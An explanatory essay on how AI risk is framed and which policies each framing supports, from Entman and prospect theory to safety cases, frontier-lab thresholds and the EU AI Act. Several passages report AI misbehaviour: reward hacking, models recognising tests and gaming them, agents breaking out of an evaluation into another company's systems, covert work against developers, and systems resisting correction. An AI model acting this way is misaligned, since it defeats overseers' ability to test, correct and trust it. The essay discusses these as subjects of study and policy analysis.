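# How AI risk is framed, and which policies each framing supports

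## What a framing is and how it leads to a remedy

A framing is a way of describing an issue that selects some of its aspects and so suggests a problem, a cause, a judgement and a remedy. The idea has roots in psychology and sociology, and scholars of politics and the news media use it to explain why people who face the same issue often favour different policies. For example, many people agree that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous, but they have different dangers in mind. Some worry that its makers may lose control of it, and they tend to want more laboratory research. Others want schools to change because they worry that pupils who let AI write their essays will never learn to write.

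### Some terms from AI

Much of the present argument concerns language models. A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. By repeating this step, it can write an answer, an essay or computer code. Developers produce its behaviour through training rather than by writing it out line by line. They run the program on an enormous body of examples and keep adjusting its internal numbers, of which there may be billions, so that the output moves closer to what they want. They can test the result, but they cannot simply read off from the numbers what the model will do in a new situation, and a good deal of the technical worry about AI starts with this limitation.

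An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. It is now usually a language model with access to tools, and it might search the web, run programs and send messages. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as through a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

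### Entman's four functions

Much of the research on framing in the news draws on *Framing*, an article by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, or more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A writer can use framing to define a problem, name its cause, morally judge whoever or whatever caused it, and recommend a treatment.

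Entman's example is American news coverage during the cold war. Reporters treated certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression, and commended American support for the other side. A framing leads to a remedy because readers who have accepted the problem, its cause and the moral judgment need very little persuading to accept the solution. A reporter who had traced the same civil war to the price of land would have led readers towards land reform.

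One sentence can perform several of the four functions, and a text does not have to perform all of them. For example, someone can warn that AI may kill everyone without proposing a remedy.

What a writer leaves out may matter as much as what they include. According to Entman, American politicians before the 1991 Gulf War argued over whether to attack Iraq immediately or give sanctions more time first, but tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists therefore did not treat negotiation as news, few people came to support it, and politicians felt no pressure to take it up. So people can disagree strongly while sharing the same framing. For example, two officials who disagree about whether to test a new AI model for three months or six both assume that the company will release it.

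A single word can also carry a framing. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, argues that once a term such as "affirmative action" is widely used, a speaker who prefers another term may lose credibility or confuse people. Similarly, calling the central problem of AI "the alignment problem" places it in the gap between a system's goals and its makers' intentions. Someone who objects to those intentions has to start by explaining why the word does not fit.

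Specialists also see omissions in the common stories about AI. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars said that popular accounts alternate between presenting AI as a threat and as a miracle cure, with little about what people might want from it in daily life. Such accounts are the visible part of what sociologists call sociotechnical imaginaries, or shared visions of a technological future. The findings are the scholars' opinions, and Chubb and colleagues did not count the stories themselves. The interviews also took place before chatbots became a mass product.

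A framing in a text does not necessarily influence its readers, because they bring their own habits of thought. Entman states that finding a framing in a text does not show that it influenced the audience.

### The same facts in different words

Psychologists first studied framing in a much narrower sense. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes described by how many people would be saved, and another group chose between two described by how many would die.

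| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | A: 200 people live. 72% chose it | B: one-third chance that all 600 live, two-thirds chance that nobody does. 28% chose it |
| Deaths (155 people) | C: 400 people die. 22% chose it | D: one-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 do. 78% chose it |

If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme. B and D are the same gamble, which leaves ⅓ × 600 = 200 people alive on average, as many as the sure option. Someone who cares only about outcomes should therefore give the same answer to both versions. But the share choosing the sure option fell from 72 per cent in the first version to 22 per cent in the second.

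Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with a model they call prospect theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life adds a little less to the total than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth ⅓ × √600, or about 8.2, so people prefer the sure option. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, the certain loss of 400 weighs √400, or 20, while a two-thirds chance of losing 600 weighs ⅔ × √600, or about 16.3, so people prefer the gamble. Only the reference point differs, because the first wording leads people to start from everyone dying and the second from everyone living. In the full theory, people also give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities,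 which pushes their choices in the same directions.

The effect has been replicated, though at a smaller size. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries. In the wider data release from the same survey, *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, about 66 per cent chose the sure option when they read of lives saved and about 37 per cent when they read of deaths, a gap of roughly 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981. Rachev and colleagues found no relation between the framing effect and how well people reported following health precautions. The disease problem did not ask about those precautions, so this is weak evidence either way, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a shift in questionnaire answers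 carries over into how people behave.

There is also some doubt that the respondents were irrational. A speaker who says that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third do not, has probably given a hint about her own view. Brugman (2025) uses this example in *Equivalence and emphasis frames* to argue that logically equivalent statements can convey different information.

### Different facts

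The disease problem is an example of what Brugman calls equivalence framing, in which the wording changes but the facts stay the same. In emphasis framing, speakers stress different facts about the same issue. Entman cites a study by the political scientists Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock, in which most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, but most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Because the two questions are not equivalent, a person who cares about both privacy and infection can answer them differently without making the kind of mistake that Tversky and Kahneman had in mind.

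People who disagree about AI usually cite different facts. One person cites a test in which a model deceived the people supervising it, and another cites students who cannot explain the essays they have just handed in. Both reports may be true, and neither follows from the other, so the two sides have to argue about which facts matter more and what caused them. Sometimes they disagree only about wording. For example, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is the same as a 90 per cent chance of none, but the second sounds better. Showing that both sides have described the same thing can end that kind of dispute, but not one over different facts.

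Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue in *The End of Framing as we Know it* that Entman's definition is too loose to be useful, because almost any difference between two messages counts as a difference in framing. If one group reads about jobs and another about extinction, and their opinions diverge, the cause may be new information or a better argument. They would like scholars to drop the general term and return to the older, narrower meaning.

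This objection is serious for experiments, including survey experiments on AI, where researchers often give groups texts that differ in content. It has less force when the aim is to compare what people include in their descriptions of AI danger and which policies they draw from them, because those differences in content are what is being studied. The narrow meaning would also leave out most political argument, since politicians rarely just reword the same statistics. Brugman, citing a review she wrote with Christian Burgers, says that about nine in ten of the political framing experiments they reviewed used emphasis framings.

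### Reading a remedy backwards

Laws and policies often tell people what to do without explicitly stating the problem they address. In *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach*, the political theorist Carol Bacchi (2012) offers a method for analysing such texts, based on the premise that what people propose to do about something reveals what they think needs to change. If an employer offers training courses to help women win promotion, the implied problem is that women lack training. The employer has not mentioned the habits of the managers who decide on promotions, and the courses will not change them.

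Bacchi starts from the remedy and asks six things about it:

- what problem the proposal implies
- which assumptions lie beneath that view of the problem
- how people came to see the problem in this way
- what the proposal leaves unexamined, and whether one could think of the problem differently
- what effects this view of the problem has
- who spreads and defends it, and how others might challenge it

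She then asks analysts to apply the same questions to their own proposals. She is looking for assumptions that policy makers may be too familiar with to notice, rather than deliberate spin.

An invented rule might read, "Before a company releases a frontier model, an accredited laboratory must test it for dangerous capabilities, and the company must send the results to the ministry." This remedy implies that the problem is companies releasing models whose abilities no outsider has checked. The drafters assume that the danger lies in the model, that a laboratory can find it, and that it is already there on the day of testing. They also assume that release is the moment that matters, so the rule does not cover how the company uses the model internally before then. The idea probably comes from the way governments already approve medicines.

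A model could pass every test and still do the homework of half a country's teenagers, which the rule does not address. The rule also gives no one a reason to ask whether the company should have built the model. As for effects, the rule creates business for laboratories, gives companies a reason to train models to pass, and may tempt the ministry to treat a pass as proof of safety. A critic who thinks the main danger is in schools might instead propose that pupils do some of their writing without AI. That proposal also rests on an unstated assumption, that pupils learn to think by writing, and Bacchi's method requires the critic to examine it.

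Bao-Chau Pham and Sarah Davies applied the method to the European Union's proposed AI Act in a 2024 article, which Bacchi summarises in *Governing AI*. They started from the Act's risk tiers and worked back through related policy documents. They found two conflicting problems: Europe needs AI to be productive, and some AI threatens the rights of European citizens. Sorting systems by risk let officials hold both views at once. Pham and Davies also asked whom the word "citizens" leaves out, and mentioned migrants.

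Bacchi holds that there are no problems as such, only representations of problems, although she adds that troubling conditions are real and that some accounts of them are better than others. Her method does not require so strong a view, so one can use her questions without deciding whether she is right. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can do so however we describe it, and the description affects only whether anyone checks for that ability.

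### Five framings and four questions

Five framings cover much of what people mean when they call AI dangerous.

- In the technical framing, AI danger is a system that does not do what its makers or users intended. People who see it this way mostly want better training methods and better tests, and they look to engineers to supply them.
- In the regulatory framing, AI danger is a hazard that authorities can list, rank and keep within accepted limits. The natural measures are those that governments already apply to medicines and aircraft, such as licences, inspections and fines.
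- In the cognitive framing, AI danger is damage to people's ability to think, judge, learn and decide for themselves. A system that works exactly as intended can do this damage, so the remedies concern how people use AI and how companies design it for them.
- In the cultural framing, AI danger is a change in how a society makes and passes on its language, knowledge, art and customs. The loss may show only across many people's work, which directs attention to institutions such as publishers, schools and archives.
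- In the wisdom framing, AI danger is technical power growing faster than the human judgement needed to use it well. Its supporters tend to ask for slower development, or for better ways of making decisions before the power arrives.

The five framings can be compared on four questions: what is wrong, what causes it, who must act, and what should be done. The questions follow Entman's list, except that "who must act" replaces his moral judgement because it is usually the central issue in policy arguments. The party to blame for a harm may not be the one that must act, since a company may cause a harm that only a legislature can stop.

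The division into framings is a tool for analysis, and real documents mix them. The invented testing rule combines a technical idea of danger with a regulatory remedy. People mix framings too. An engineer who works on alignment may also worry about AI's effect on her son's homework. Some cases fit more than one framing. If a chatbot flatters its users and agrees with whatever they believe, an engineer can call that a fault in training and a psychologist can call it harm to the users' judgement. Both are right, but the engineer will want to retrain the chatbot, while the psychologist may want to warn its users or teach them to seek disagreement elsewhere.

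## AI danger as a technical failure

Most people who see AI danger as a technical failure ask for research and testing. Some doubt that anyone can fix the problem in time, and they ask governments to stop the most advanced AI work altogether.

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a paper by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real AI system. Public debate about accidents had focused on machines far more intelligent than humans. The researchers thought these extreme scenarios encouraged vague speculation, and they wanted problems that people could start experimenting on straight away. Dario Amodei, the first author, now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

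### Five causes of accidents

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. The program tries an action, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts itself to score higher next time. The designers write the rule for the score, called the reward function. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot that learns this way and described five things that could go wrong.

- The robot may cause side effects because its reward covers only the task. If it earns points for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way.
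- It may find a way to score well without doing the job, which engineers call reward hacking. If it earns points for seeing no mess, it can disable its own camera.
- Its designers may know what they want but have no time to check every decision. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but nobody wants it to ask about each object on the floor. The technical name for this problem is scalable oversight.
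- It may do damage while it is still experimenting. Trying out different ways to mop is useful, but putting a wet mop into an electrical socket is a bad idea even once.
- It may meet conditions that its training did not include. Habits that it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory. Engineers call this distributional shift.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong reward function. The problem of scalable oversight arises when designers know what they want but can check for it only occasionally. A robot with the right reward function can still cause harm through bad experiments or in unfamiliar conditions, because it has not learned enough. In every case the harm comes from a gap between what the designers wanted and what the robot does, so the designers have to act.

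These problems are harder than they look because the designers cannot list everything the robot should avoid damaging. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every second it takes. Driving straight through the vase takes 4 seconds and scores 6, while the route around it takes 7 seconds and scores 3. The designers can subtract 50 points for a broken vase, but they would also need penalties for damaging the lamp, the socket, food and anything else in the room.

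A more general solution is to take away points for any change to the room, in proportion to the distance d(sₜ, s₀) between its current state sₜ and its starting state s₀. But the robot would then also resist changes that it did not cause, and might stop people from moving their own chairs. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That helps, but standing still is not always safe, since a robot carrying a heavy box may do harm by stopping suddenly. The measure of distance matters too, because a spinning fan can count as constant or constantly changing, depending on how the program represents it.

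Amodei and colleagues also considered limiting the robot's influence over its surroundings. One can measure influence in bits, as the amount of information that passes from the robot's choice of actions to the later state of the world. By that measure, a robot whose only choice is whether to press a button has one bit of influence, even if the button cuts the power to a million homes. They presented all of these ideas as preliminary.

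*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned these problems into tests. It presented a set of very simple game worlds, each built around a problem such as side effects or reward hacking, and added the problem of whether people can interrupt a program at any time. Two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the visible reward but failed where it did not match what the designers wanted. This was expected, because neither algorithm had any way to deal with the mismatch. Even these simple games gave researchers a way to measure whether a proposed fix worked.

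### Malfunctions in the International AI Safety Report

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) summarises malfunctions as unreliability, brittle behaviour and unsafe output in operational settings. The panel also counts loss of control as a type of malfunction, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it.

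The three categories can apply to a single product, such as an AI agent that handles a company's email. If a fraudster uses it to write scam messages, that is malicious use. If an employee asks it to tidy an inbox and it deletes the contracts, that is a malfunction, which Amodei and colleagues would have called a side effect. If it works so well that companies everywhere dismiss their clerks, the harm is systemic. Better training might have prevented the malfunction but would not restore the clerks' jobs.

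The technical framing now covers only one of three categories of risk, although worries about losing control still fit most naturally there. Xavier concludes that different kinds of risk need different measures. He also argues that the results public bodies get from AI depend largely on their own routines and lines of responsibility, which no test of a model will reveal.

The causes identified in 2016 for imaginary robots also apply to language models. OpenAI was still trying to prevent reward hacking when it published training guidelines in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends cleaning up training data and penalising models that exploit weaknesses in their test environments.

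### Research, tests and thresholds

If a system may pursue the wrong goal, an obvious remedy is to fund alignment research. But companies release new models while that research is unfinished, so they also need a way to judge how dangerous each model is. A model's abilities are easier to test than its goals, and a model that cannot write a working cyberattack will not carry one out, whatever its goals. Capability tests can therefore give some reassurance before anyone has solved alignment, but only about models that cannot yet do the dangerous thing.

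Companies set thresholds, levels of capability at which they promise to take extra precautions, because a test is of little use unless the company has decided how to respond to the result. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, all three company policies combined capability tests with conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards were too weak. Google DeepMind's plan had a similar trigger, requiring internal councils to approve the response once a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

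OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. In August, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* had reported that the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds.

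Anthropic has had more trouble with thresholds. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company not to train models beyond a certain capability unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. But in biology, for example, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). A threshold does little to help a company decide whether to stop if nobody can tell whether the model has crossed it.

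In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the automatic pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that, under version 3.0 of the policy, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that if the company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises that others had relied on and made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other.

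Version 3.0 relies more on goals and published arguments. Anthropic keeps a public roadmap of safety work and publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. One goal was to automate the search for ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, with a method at least as good as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this as complete in October, almost three months early. That is real progress on defence, but the goal did not include a point at which the company would stop. Mowshowitz, who also examined the new policy in detail, describes it as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company's judgement.

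### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. Under a threshold, a company carries on as normal until a test shows danger, whereas a safety case requires it to give reasons for thinking that the system is safe, and a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of frontier models should be able to give such reasons for both developing and deploying a system.

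A safety case has to meet a lower standard than proof. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic sketched what one might contain and wrote that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world was probably infeasible. They wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. They thought a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

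Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how such an argument might look. To argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own, the company makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that severe and pervasive misalignment which nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four kinds of evidence:

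- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes that people had deliberately designed to be adversarial
- an examination of how it trained the models in question
- an assessment of how those models behave

Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are supposed to justify "very unlikely". This is reasonable if they can fail separately. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and that each of three checks would miss the fault half the time but never raise a false alarm. If the checks are independent, all three miss it with probability ⅛, and a model that passes them has about a 3 per cent chance of being misaligned. But if the model recognises when people are testing it, and behaves well for that reason, it may pass all three checks in the same way. They then count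 as one check, and the chance is about 11 per cent. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument, because its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment, which is somewhat questionable because the assessment is about Claude models.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) has since proposed using safety cases much earlier. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because OpenAI doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The earlier timing is the important change, because companies had mostly tested models before release, but in July OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of another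 AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation.

The documents should cover three layers of protection: training that discourages bad behaviour, containment that stops a model from reaching the outside world, and live monitoring. According to Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a colleague from outside the training team looks for flaws in the documents' argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, training pauses automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply after OpenAI deploys a model.

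By November OpenAI had extended the approach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and another before outside release. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. During training, OpenAI depends heavily on keeping models off the live internet and inside closed computing environments, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. This is a considerable concession, because engineers began with the aim of building a system that pursues the right goal, and OpenAI now plans for the possibility that it has not built one.

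Outside checks are important because the people who write these arguments work for the company that wants to train the model. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. It will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if they did. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders the same access as employees. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but its team may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

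### Repair or halt

All these measures rest on the hope that careful people can find the fault and correct or contain it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that is among the oldest organisations working on alignment, shares a similar diagnosis but rejects that hope. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI can far exceed human ability, that very capable systems will pursue goals persistently, and that current training methods do not let developers choose those goals. It concludes that a superintelligent system would very probably have the wrong goals and would kill everyone. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of such systems, and wants governments to prepare the legal and technical means to enforce one.

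People who see AI danger as a technical failure agree on the problem and much of the cause but want opposite remedies, where Entman's account might lead one to expect agreement. They disagree about how hard the failure is to fix and whether anyone would get a second attempt.

Engineers usually learn from failures. Investigators examine a crashed aircraft, the manufacturer changes the design, and later aircraft are safer. Supporters of testing expect AI developers to learn in a similar way, because weaker models show faults such as reward hacking while people can still correct them, and each generation provides evidence about the next. MIRI argues that this works only while people stay in control. Once a system is powerful enough to prevent its own correction, people may have no chance to learn from its first serious failure. Good behaviour in weaker models is also poor evidence that such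 a system will behave well, because it has options that those models never had.

Because models can recognise tests, passing one becomes weaker evidence as models improve. This strengthens MIRI's case for a halt but does not settle it. OpenAI recommends measuring how often models recognise tests and blocking progress when the rate exceeds a set level. If that measurement works, developers will at least know when to distrust their results, but nobody has shown that it will keep working on much more capable models. The case for a halt therefore depends on how quickly capabilities grow compared with the tools for checking them, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

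A halt is hard to arrange because it must include every state and company able to do the work. Kaplan's objection to stopping alone does not apply to an international halt, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors, but it does explain why a company might support a general halt and still refuse to stop first. Testing is easier to begin because one developer can start immediately on its own.

Some positions fall in between. A safety case with a veto is a conditional halt if senior leaders are willing to use the veto. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI similarly holds that developers should not pursue AI that improves itself without human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely". MIRI's staff could accept that condition but would disagree with OpenAI about what evidence could ever satisfy it.

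### What the framing leaves out

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to looking for safety inside the model at all. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) gives the example of a request for a persuasive email, which could be ordinary marketing or could link to a fraudulent website. The wording may be identical in both cases, and the model has no way to check where the link leads, so training it to refuse fraud will not help much. Email providers that scan links are better placed to detect the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model.

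They are largely right about misuse, but less so about accidents. When an agent breaks out of its test environment, the agent itself creates the danger, and no email provider can stop it. Defenders can also cite the definition of a safety case that Anthropic's researchers borrowed from the UK's AI Safety Institute, which concerns a specific application in a specific environment. A company that follows this definition has to consider how people will use the system. In practice it may not, and OpenAI's September guidelines covered only the stages before deployment.

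Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe raised a related complaint about institutions in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020), which compared the 2016 problems with real incidents. They found that the existing vocabulary captured some of what had gone wrong, but that a fuller account had to include the people and organisations around each system. They also noticed that the definition of an accident depends on what the designer intended. If a ministry builds a system to reject doubtful benefit claims, and it rejects them exactly as the ministry wished, the result is not an accident under the 2016 definition, even if some honest claimants go hungry.

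Defenders reply that the field has broadened since 2016. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) mentions a later survey, by Hendrycks and colleagues, that includes monitoring and systemic effects in AI safety. The dissenting reports and vetoes at OpenAI also change an organisation rather than a model. This answers part of the complaint, but both OpenAI measures give power to senior staff and other employees. Neither would help the rejected claimants, who have no say in what the designers intend.

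Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe focus more on incentives. In *Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure* (2019), they argue that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse see only the last step in a chain of causes. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The crash looked like an accident, and the car's software had failed to respond properly, but engineers had also turned off the emergency braking, partly because a car that kept stopping would look bad beside competitors' cars. Either better software or less competitive pressure on the engineers might have saved the pedestrian.

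Structural risk can arise without a technical fault or malicious use. Suppose one country develops AI that is very good at locating another's nuclear missiles. The system works perfectly, so an engineer would find nothing to repair, and nobody has used it to attack. The other country may still fear losing its missiles in a first strike and put them on higher alert, which makes war by mistake more likely.

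Anthropic's change of policy is a good example from inside the AI industry. The company changed its rule on pausing largely because competitors were carrying on and governments had not acted. It did not announce that its models had become safer or that its earlier worries were wrong. Test results alone would not have revealed the reason for the change. Mowshowitz goes further in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that even if developers solved alignment completely, competition would push people to hand more and more authority to AI systems, because each transfer would bring some local advantage. Humans could end up with little control even if every system did what its owner asked.

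Defenders of this framing answer that alignment is still necessary, because a world without competition could also build a system with the wrong goals. They add that companies would have less reason to neglect alignment if it were cheap. Amodei and colleagues said in 2016 that they supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but had chosen a different problem. That division of labour is sensible for researchers but less so for a government, which has limited money and attention and might fund the laboratories while leaving the competition between them unchanged.

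The same gaps appear in much academic writing on extinction. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases and selected 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. At least two of them read each paper. They found many comparisons between machines and humans and much speculation about machine consciousness, but few papers discussed the infrastructure behind AI, the power of large technology companies, or politics. They also thought many of the bold claims lacked support.

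Defenders can fairly object to the sample used by Bareis and colleagues. The review excludes preprints, company reports and online essays, where, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, much of the work on AI safety appears. They also searched for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", which an engineer writing about reward hacking may never use. So the review is good evidence about academic papers on extinction but much weaker evidence about technical safety work. Bareis and colleagues recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how AI fits into society now. Engineers who worry about loss of control have their own reason to agree, because whether anyone could shut down a misaligned system would depend partly on who owned the data centre and how many hospitals and banks relied on the system.

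## AI danger as a matter for regulation

Anthropic was able to drop its automatic pause in February 2026 because it had written the rule itself. People who treat AI danger as a matter for regulation want rules that a company cannot drop. In support of such rules, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that the leading AI laboratories are under heavy pressure to outdo one another whatever the consequences for society, and that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the cost of the harm it causes. On this view, part of the danger arises because companies can leave those costs to other people, so legislators and inspectors have to act as well as engineers.

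### From a worry to a duty

Governments mostly respond to AI danger with risk regulation, an approach much older than AI. With toys, for example, parents worry that small children will choke, so legislators name that harm and rank toys by how likely they are to cause it, with toys for the youngest children at the top. They attach a duty to those toys, such as leaving out small parts. Inspectors then test samples, and manufacturers that have broken the rule pay a fine. Manufacturers find it useful to have the parents' worry turned into a size limit in millimetres, but the limit does not address other concerns, such as a parent's belief that her son has too many toys.

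The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, follows the same steps. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. An AI system here is a product with a particular purpose, such as software that sorts job applications. A general-purpose model is the language model such a product is built on. It has thousands of purposes, so legislators cannot rank it by purpose.

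| Category | Example | Main duty | Applies from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | Social scoring | Do not sell or use it | February 2025, with two more bans from December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk system | Software that grades exams | Manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% |
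| System that needs disclosure | Chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose model | Large language model | Document the model and summarise its training data | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

The Act imposes few or no requirements on most other software, such as spam filters. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion for a prohibited practice.

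The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can become high-risk. It can be a product that already needs an outside inspection, or a safety component of one. Otherwise, its use must appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, credit, policing and education. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) summarises these duties as managing risks, controlling data quality, documenting the system, providing for human oversight and monitoring the system after the sale. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also checks its own compliance before the sale, and the authorities get involved afterwards.

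### Models with systemic risk

The Act adds stricter duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause harm across the whole European market. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an internal number in the model) for each token (a fragment of text) the model processes. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold. Legislators chose computing power as a proxy for capability because they can count it, so crossing the threshold does not mean that a model has suddenly become dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model that falls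 below the threshold.

Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show that they comply, fills in the details. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
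- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Companies' own capability tests also look for the first three risks, so regulators have adopted much of the technical framing's idea of danger. Signatories must look for other systemic risks too, but the four named ones come with a firm obligation, and a company with limited staff will probably start with those.

Commitment 8 of the Code also sets out who inside a company is responsible for a risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment, which separates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, one manager might own the risk of cyberattacks, a risk officer might support and monitor her, an internal auditor might check them both, and a board committee might oversee all three. Each needs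 enough money, staff, information and computing power for the job. Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which is harder to inspect.

### Inspectors and fines

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. But a week earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. That is a small team to check the work of companies that spend billions on each generation of models, and it will depend heavily on what the companies choose to show it.

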